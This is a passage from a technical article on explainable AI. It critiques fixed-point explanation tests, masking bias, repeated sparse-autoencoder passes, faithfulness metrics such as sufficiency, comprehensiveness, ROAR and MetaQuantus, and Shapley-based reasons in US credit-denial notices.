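A failed certificate is also hard to interpret, because the network may be reacting to the blanked-out areas. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out parts of photographs for ResNet-50, another convolutional network. The network misclassified a flatworm picture whether they removed the most important patches, the least important or random ones. Its answers included "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling", which are sensible descriptions of a grid of black squares. Across many photographs, the network's answers were largely unconnected to the original image once a quarter of it was black. In the CIFAR10 tests, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation had blanked out more than two thirds of the image by the end.

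This problem affects LIME twice, because LIME also blanks out patches to calculate its scores. When Jain and colleagues repeated LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the top patches for different colours overlapped barely more than random selections would. From the second step of the fixed point procedure onward, LIME blanks out parts of a picture that already has patches missing.

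Vision transformers process an image as a set of separate patches, so they can leave out missing patches entirely. Jain and colleagues found that they then usually kept their original prediction or chose a related class. Blacking out the patches instead removes this advantage. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly classified as "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant areas changed the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. The fixed point procedure would count this change against an explainer that had correctly kept the tumour.

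La Malfa and colleagues did try other ways of removing pixels, using layer-wise relevance propagation on CIFAR10.

| Treatment of removed pixels | Class kept | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 26% | 5.3 |
| Multiplied by 0.7 at each step | 26% | 69.5 |
| Replaced by an average image of a class | 14% | 6.9 |
| Replaced by a blurred copy | 24% | 6.6 |

They conclude that the results are robust to this choice. That is fair for blurring, which suggests that black holes alone don't explain the poor result. It is less convincing for the average images, which nearly halve the rate. The number of steps is a poor measure of the explainer because it depends heavily on the treatment. Pixels that fade by 30% at a time take dozens of steps to disappear.

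The same doubt affects their most striking finding. No dog picture in the CIFAR10 test set kept its class throughout with any of the three explainers. The network classified 57% of the reduced dog pictures as cats, 27% as horses and 14% as birds. Its accuracy on complete dog pictures was already only 59.5%, compared with 88% to 90% for other classes. La Malfa and colleagues argue that accuracy alone wouldn't reveal which features the network associates with other animals. That may be true, but the network might also classify dogs as cats when one blanks out the same number of random pixels. The finding would then be about how the network responds to damaged pictures, not about the explanations.

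Sridhar and colleagues propose a repair that takes little compute. They leave the network unchanged and add a small linear correction to its outputs, fitted so that the prediction for a masked input matches the prediction for the complete one. By their measures, this improves LIME and SHAP scores. Using it to repair the fixed point test would require care, because the correction is trained to preserve the class, which is what the test measures, so the certificate rate could rise even for random selections.

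### Keeping the class on meaningless fragments

The opposite error also occurs, since a model can keep its prediction when the remaining words make no sense. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used an early version of the procedure. They repeatedly scored the words of a text and deleted the least important one, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph. It still answered correctly when the question had been reduced to the single word "did", and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91.

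On such reading questions, people's scores fell from 81 to 32 when they saw the shortened versions. People asked to choose between a shortened question and one with random words deleted were split almost evenly. The words' importance scores also changed sharply between steps. In one question, "advertisement" went from most important to least important after a word rated least important was deleted.

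Feng and colleagues attribute the shortness of the final explanations to the models' training, which had not taught them to give less confident predictions on incomplete inputs. When they trained the models to do so, the shortest version of a reading question that preserved the answer grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on average, with no loss of accuracy on complete questions. The size of the final explanation therefore depends on how the model handles incomplete inputs, which the explainer does not control.

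Networks that classify images behave similarly. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, trained VGG16 and two other types of network on CIFAR10 and searched for the smallest set of pixels that preserved the prediction with 99% confidence. On average, this set was less than 5% of the image, and it looked meaningless to people. The pixels aren't a mistake in the explanation, because they are enough for the network to predict the class, but preserving the prediction doesn't show that the network has a sensible reason for it.

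The dots were also specific to one network. A network classified 94.8% of its own 5% selections correctly, but a second network with the same design and training data classified only 25.8% of the same selections correctly. The selections seem to depend on quirks in how each network responds to nearly blank images, which may have little to do with how it classifies complete ones.

### Repeated passes through a sparse autoencoder

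La Malfa and colleagues also applied their idea to sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a language model's internal state as a combination of a few active units from a large dictionary, then reconstruct the state from those units. Researchers call the units features, although they aren't parts of the input, and hope that each one stands for something recognisable. La Malfa and colleagues feed the reconstruction back into the autoencoder until it stops changing, without blanking anything out. They then replace the language model's internal state with the result and have the model answer a question.

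The researchers tested two of Meta's language models on questions with one-word answers. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model and questions | Original state | One pass | Two passes | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, numerical | 64% | 42% | 31% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple choice | 97% | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 26% | 7% | 1% | 2% |
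| Llama-3.1-8B, numerical | 54% | 62% | 61% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 73% | 76% | 75% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 17% | 19% | 17% | 0% |

Every run converged, and in five of the six rows almost no correct answers were left. The paper's text assigns the 93% to numerical questions, but in its table the figure is for multiple choice.

Convergence is uninformative here because it depends on the autoencoder's weights and not on whether its units describe the language model well. This is easiest to see in a simplified, linear autoencoder, which La Malfa and colleagues analyse in an appendix. Each pass multiplies every direction of the internal state by a fixed factor. A direction with a factor of 0.9 keeps 90% of its strength after one pass but only 4% after thirty. A direction with a factor of exactly 1 keeps its full strength, and if there is only one such direction,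 every question ends up at the same fixed point apart from its scale.

For the smaller model, the fixed point is a poor guide to the explanation people would actually use. After one or two passes, the model answered about as well as before or slightly better, and the active units of the two passes overlapped by about 87%. After 17 to 31 passes, it got every answer wrong. For both models, the units at the fixed point overlapped with those of the first pass by under 3%, so the fixed point is not a refinement of the original explanation.

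This makes the 93% puzzling, because the larger model's overlap was only 0.2% there too. Its later layers may have recovered the answer from information that bypassed the autoencoder. Alternatively, the fixed point may favour one letter. The right option is B in two of the three sample questions in the paper, and a model that always answered B would score very well if B were right about as often in the other questions. Counting the answers by letter would show whether the fixed point favours one. La Malfa and colleagues see a hint of a scaling law in the larger model's faster convergence and better answers, but two models, each with its own autoencoder, are too few to establish one.

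### What a lost class does reveal

The procedure detects explanations that don't suffice for the model's prediction. If an explainer highlights part of a photograph as the reason for a label, but the network gives another label when given only that part, the viewer should know, and one step is enough to find out. Later steps explain images with parts already removed rather than the original photograph, though they can show how far an explanation can shrink before the prediction changes.

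A developer then has to find the cause. If a looser threshold restores the class, the selection rule was too strict, as in the worked example. If the class returns when she blurs the removed areas instead of blackening them, the blackening caused the failure. She can also compare the explainer with random selections of the same size. If those preserve the class just as often, the explainer's selection is no better than chance. The most informative comparison is with a direct search like that of Carter and colleagues. If the search finds an equally small set of pixels that preserves the class, the explainer kept enough pixels but the wrong ones. However, the pixels found by the search may produce the class only when the rest of the picture is nearly blank.

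## Testing the tests of faithfulness

Blanking out features and watching how the output changes is also the usual way to score an explanation when there is no planted signal to check it against. A faithfulness metric is a formula that turns the result into a number. Developers use these numbers to choose an explanation method, so a faulty metric can lead them to choose a bad one. Researchers have therefore started to test the metrics too.

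### What the metrics calculate

Write s for the model's score for the class it predicted from the full input x. Two common metrics, which Jay DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020, apply to a rationale R, a set of features singled out as the reason for the prediction:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the features in R)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(everything except R)

A good rationale has low sufficiency, meaning that it nearly preserves the score on its own, and high comprehensiveness, meaning that the score falls without it. To apply these measures to an attribution, one takes its top features as the rationale R.

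Suppose a model scores 1 when three features are present, 0.6 with feature 1 alone, 0.2 with feature 2 alone, 0.6 with features 1 and 3, and 0.9 with features 2 and 3.

| Rationale | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 |
| {2} | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |

The explanation {1} is better according to sufficiency and {2} is better according to comprehensiveness, though both metrics describe the model correctly. Feature 1 raises the model's score a lot by itself, but removing it hardly lowers the score because features 2 and 3 together do nearly as well. Feature 2 raises the score only a little by itself but a lot in combination with other features.

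Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the attribution scores themselves. One subtracts a random perturbation I from the input, uses the scores φ to predict how far the output will fall, and averages the squared error:

infidelity = average of (φ₁I₁ + … + φ_dI_d − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

If every feature is coded as 1 (present) or 0 (absent), the predicted fall is the sum of the deleted features' scores. The result depends on which deletions one chooses. In the first section's worked example, the output is 20 with both features, 2 with x₁ alone and 0 otherwise, which gives these values:

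| Scores of x₁ and x₂ | Infidelity, deleting one feature at a time | Infidelity, deleting both |
|---|---|---|
| Fall when each is deleted alone (20, 18) | 0 | 324 |
| Shapley values (11, 9) | 81 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients (8, 12) | 90 | 0 |
| Gradient times input (20, 36) | 162 | 1,296 |

Exact Shapley values are therefore perfect or poor depending on the deletions, although gradient times input does badly either way.

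*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a four-feature model and three attributions for the same output. One attribution is best by infidelity, another by sufficiency and the third by comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so these criteria can disagree even when the model is well behaved.

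### Deletion makes unnatural inputs

All of these metrics depend on the model's output for altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. The output can fall because the deleted pixels mattered or because the network reacted to the gaps, as ResNet-50 did with partly blacked-out photographs, and the metrics don't distinguish between the two.

Unnatural inputs can also make an explanation look better than it is. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, reducing a question to the single word "did" raised the model's confidence from 0.78 to 0.91. This gives "did" a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, which is better than the complete question's value of zero.

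Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called remove and retrain (ROAR).

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Overwrite the highest-scoring pixels in each.
3. Train a new network of the same design on the altered training images.
4. Measure how much less accurate it is than the original.

The new network was trained on images with overwritten pixels, so they are no longer unusual. But it is a different network, which can make a correct attribution look wrong. For example, the ice cream model uses only the first of two thermometers. A correct attribution ranks that thermometer first, ROAR removes it, and the retrained model learns to use the other one. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the correct attribution gets the worst possible result.

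*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) points out that ROAR also can't assess a single heatmap, because it gives one result for a method on a whole dataset. Rong and colleagues (2022) identified another flaw, which is that the retrained network can learn from the shape of the overwritten area. If an explainer selects exactly the strokes of a handwritten 3, the overwritten area is still shaped like a 3. Their alternative, ROAD, hides the outline by filling the area with values estimated from neighbouring pixels, plus noise.

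### Checks borrowed from psychology

Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if its results are consistent. Checking whether a faithfulness metric is valid would require knowing the right attributions. But an unreliable test can't be valid, so Tomsett and colleagues checked reliability. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later adapted two of their checks.

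They trained one network on CIFAR10 and made heatmaps for 10,000 test images with four attribution methods and an edge detector. They then applied three metrics:

- Highest-first deletion removes pixels starting with the highest score and averages the fall in output, so a large value is good.
- Lowest-first deletion starts at the other end, so a small value is good.
- The correlation metric changes single pixels and compares the effect of each with its score.

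Tomsett and colleagues tested whether each metric ranks the methods consistently from image to image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for chance agreement. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and the highest value here was 0.48. For the correlation metric, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.18. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the best method may really differ from image to image, in which case even a perfect metric would rank the methods differently.

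Reversing the order of deletion changed the ranking, which is harder to excuse. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the highest-scoring pixels were deleted first, while the edge detector, which doesn't use the network, was among the best when the lowest-scoring pixels were deleted first. This is partly because edge detectors give low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and overwriting these removes little information. Also, the lowest-scoring pixels for SHAP and gradient times input have strongly negative scores and may matter a great deal. The fill colour affected the ranking too. When the highest-scoring pixels were deleted first, gradient times input came first if the average colour replaced them, and SHAP came first if random colours did.

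For SHAP heatmaps, the values from highest-first and lowest-first deletion had a correlation of 0.77 across images. The correlation should be negative, because a good heatmap should have a high value on one metric and a low value on the other. (Tomsett and colleagues don't mention reversing the sign of either metric.) A likely explanation is that the network loses confidence in some images no matter what one deletes, so both metrics partly measure how fragile an image's classification is.

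Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration from one network. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues compared eight attribution methods more broadly, on six networks and four image datasets. They called two rankings strongly correlated if their correlation was above 0.8.

| What differs between the rankings | Strongly correlated |
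|---|---|
| Network | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of deletion | 0 of 9 |

The rankings hardly changed between versions of the same network saved later in training, so they aren't just noise. But a developer can't assume that the method that ranked highest on someone else's network will also rank highest on hers. Replacing simple deletion with ROAD didn't help, since none of the rankings from the four test cases it was tried on were strongly correlated.

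Duan and colleagues combined 26 rankings into a leaderboard, and gradient times input ranked first. They believe that using a wide range of cases helps even out the effect of unnatural inputs, but averaging doesn't remove an error that all the cases share.

### Two ways for a metric to fail

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that if nobody can verify an explanation, nobody can verify a score for it either. They therefore look for behaviour that no good metric should show. Their software, MetaQuantus, checks image-attribution metrics for two kinds of failure.

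A metric lacks noise resilience if it reacts to changes that don't matter. To test for this, MetaQuantus adds noise to the image or the network's weights, but too little to change the predicted class, and checks whether the metric's values and its ranking of explainers stay the same. MetaQuantus also tests "adversary reactivity", which is whether the metric reacts to changes that do matter, by adding enough noise to change the predicted class. The values should then get worse. The overall score averages four measurements and ranges from 0 to 1.

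Of ten metrics tested on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, the two that measure faithfulness had the highest and lowest scores. Pixel-flipping, which deletes pixels in order of their attribution scores, got 0.698. Faithfulness correlation, which compares the summed attribution scores of random sets of pixels with the effect of replacing them, got 0.480. After slight noise was added, each of the three explainers kept its rank under faithfulness correlation only about a third of the time, as expected if the ranking were random. Under pixel-flipping, they kept their ranks about 71% of the time.

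Hedström and colleagues note that no metric reached the optimum of 1. This is partly due to the scale, because one of the four measurements is the average p-value of a test for whether slight noise changed the values. If noise only moves the values up and down at random, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5.

The reactivity test has a more basic problem. Gradient times input explains a linear model exactly, whatever its weights are. Recomputing the attribution after scrambling the weights therefore gives an exact explanation of the scrambled model, and a valid faithfulness metric should still give it the highest score. MetaQuantus would lower the metric's rating for this. Conversely, a program could do well on the test by returning the network's confidence in the original class plus a fixed bonus for each explainer, without using the explanations at all. Hedström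 and colleagues themselves warn that reliability doesn't imply validity.

### Why agreement is a poor standard

Researchers have also judged explanations by whether they agree with established methods. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that a language model's attention weights don't explain its predictions, because the weights rank words differently from gradient-based scores. Others then cited closer agreement as evidence that their own methods were more faithful.

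*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) applied this standard to the established methods. It compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP on five text datasets, using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ was 0.43 for a recurrent network, an older type of language model, but only 0.11 for DistilBERT, which means that two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order on average. These averages exclude comparisons of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with the SHAP versions built on them, which agree partly because they share an algorithm.

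Neely and colleagues reject agreement between methods as the right standard. By that standard, at most one of these methods could be close to the ideal for DistilBERT. But a ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, so several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, there may be no answer to which word matters more.

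Rank correlation can also exaggerate disagreement, as *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) argues. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.90, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and another gives the same words 0.90, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The methods agree that the first word matters far more than the rest, but τ is 0. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the scores themselves, is above 0.99. This doesn't explain the low agreement above, though. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), the extended version of the study by Neely, Schouten and colleagues, reports similar results with Pearson correlation.

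The extended version recommends checking whether explanations match human intuition for the task, but this check would count against a faithful explanation of a faulty model.

### Editing a model to know the answer

Researchers can test a metric's validity if they know which of two explanations is more faithful. For attributions, Chan and colleagues (2022) proposed counting how often a metric rates real scores as more faithful than random ones. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) extended the idea to explanations that language models give in words. Random text would be too easy to reject, so they edited the models instead.

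For example, they made one copy of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another copy treat her as a lawyer. Asked whether she is a singer, both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy but not the second. A metric's diagnosticity is the share of cases in which it scores the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one, and guessing would achieve 0.5.

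They named the framework Causal Diagnosticity and tested it on four tasks with two small language models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (9 billion). These are some of the results for fact-checking questions like the one about Rihanna.

| Metric | What it examines | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Effect of replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Early answering | Effect of cutting the reasoning short | 0.75 | 0.42 |
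| Adding mistakes | Effect of errors in the reasoning | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Paraphrasing | Effect of rewording the reasoning | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP | Whether the answer and the reasoning have similar SHAP scores | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual edits | Whether the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The metric that replaces the reasoning with dots identified the faithful explanation 82% of the time for one model and 28% for the other, so a developer who doesn't know which case applies learns little from it. No metric was better than chance for both models on all four tasks. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring significantly above chance (0.5) in five of the eight model-task combinations. In further tests with models of up to 72 billion parameters, the metrics didn't consistently improve with model size.

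The metric in the last row gives only a yes or a no, so the two explanations usually tie. Zaman and Srivastava count ties as failures, so the zeros don't mean that the metric is always wrong. For early answering on Qwen, diagnosticity rose from 0.03 to 0.75 when they used the change in the model's probabilities instead of a yes or a no.

The method works only if the edits change the model as intended. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more probable under the edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was for the fact-checking questions, but less than half the time for analogies such as "Athens is to Greece as Paris is to France". The analogy results may therefore reflect failed edits more than the quality of the metrics. None of these results apply directly to feature attributions, although CC-SHAP uses attributions to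 judge prose explanations.

### Letting a metric choose the explanation

If no single explainer is reliable, one could run several and use a metric to choose among their scores. Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, do this with a metric they call truthfulness. For each feature in tabular data, they raise and lower the value slightly and run the model. A positive score is truthful if the output rises and falls with the feature, a negative score if the output moves the opposite way, and a score of zero if the output stays about the same. The meta-explanation keeps only truthful scores and gives a feature zero if none of its scores is truthful.

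The metric is simple and tests something readers want to know, but it can reject correct attributions. For the function 3x − 2x² at x = 1, SHAP correctly gives x a score of 1. Because the function falls as x rises further, the metric classifies this score as untruthful. If the other explainers agree with SHAP, the meta-explanation gives x a score of zero, even though x produced the entire output. Mollas and colleagues concede that SHAP isn't meant to show which way the output will move, but they say users read it that way.

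The combined explanation always scores at least as high on truthfulness as every explainer it draws on, because it was assembled to do well on that metric. A high score therefore doesn't show that it is better in any other sense. The combined explanation can also mix a SHAP value for one feature with a LIME coefficient for another, in which case the total has no clear meaning.

### What "faithful" leaves open

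Shanklin and colleagues argue that many metrics conflict because "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation is faithful if its claim about the model is true, but a list of scores or features doesn't specify a claim. A rationale could mean that the selected features are enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depends on them. Each metric supplies the missing claim through its rules for which inputs to compare, how to assess the model's response and how to aggregate the results.

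| Metric | Comparison | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Perturbed inputs | Scores should predict the change in output | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with random sets of features replaced | Larger summed scores should go with larger falls | Correlation |
| Sufficiency | Only the rationale | Output should stay high | None needed |
| Comprehensiveness | Everything except the rationale | Output should fall | None needed |

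They describe eight metrics for attributions and rationales in this way. ROAR doesn't fit, because it changes the model as well as the input.

On this view, sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure different things, and no further experiment will show which is right in general. People have to justify their choice by what the explanation is for. This explains the reversals in the small examples well, but it doesn't account for every conflict. If slight noise reshuffles a metric's ranking as much as chance would, the metric is a bad measurement for any purpose.

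### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to the notices in which US lenders state their principal reasons for refusing credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference applicant, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among the factors, and gives those with the largest shares as the reasons.

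Shanklin and colleagues show that this ranks the possible notices in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation would. They then ask whether the purpose of the notices justifies the choices behind that metric.

They find fairly clear reasons to compare the refused applicant with a reference applicant close to the threshold for approval. The notice explains why the lender refused her instead of approving her, and it should help her see where she fell short. A reference near the threshold suits both purposes, and one of the official examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses someone at a favourable 75th percentile on every measure. If the lender compares her with someone that strong, it could tell her to improve something that already meets the standard for approval.

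Interactions between features are harder. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting her credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the record of her credit use was wrong, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

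Sufficiency and comprehensiveness again favour different answers. The four factors together add 9.5.

| Reasons named | Comprehensiveness: fall if she corrects these | Sufficiency: fall if she corrects only the others |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history, credit use | 4 | 5.5 |
| Credit use, late payments | 7 | 6.5 |

The bank's notice is best on sufficiency, because late payments and inquiries alone account for more of the risk than any other pair. The last notice is more useful for an applicant who wants to know what to correct.

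Shanklin and colleagues don't propose replacing Shapley values with the effect of correcting each factor alone. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so a notice based on that method would list neither. They conclude that the purpose of the notices gives competing reasons for choosing a method in this case, and that anyone who uses the Shapley ranking has to explain why shares of responsibility should determine what the applicant is told.

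### Whether the regress ends here

Research on metrics can seem to confirm the regress argument. Metrics check attributions, MetaQuantus checks metrics, and Zaman and Srivastava needed another measure to check the edits used in their own test. Adding more levels of checking won't help if no one specifies what the original attribution is supposed to show.

The chain of explanations and tests can stop once a claim is definite enough to be true or false. For example, the bank can check "Correcting your credit use would lower your risk score by 4" by running the model once on the corrected application, and nobody has to explain or score the result. The attribution is still useful if it suggested which claim to check.

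The remaining question is which claim the applicant should receive, and that depends on what the explanation is for. The reasons for that choice come from the law and from what applicants need, and another explainer can't supply them. A regulator can end the dispute by deciding, even if some people think the decision is wrong.

This is better than an endless chain, but it gives power to whoever chooses the definition of faithfulness. If the bank chooses, it can pick a definition under which its preferred notice does best, much as Bordt and colleagues warned that it can pick a convenient explanation. An examiner should therefore ask for the definition and its justification before the bank produces any notices. A leaderboard of attribution methods involves no applicant and no law, so there is no basis for deciding which method is the most faithful.
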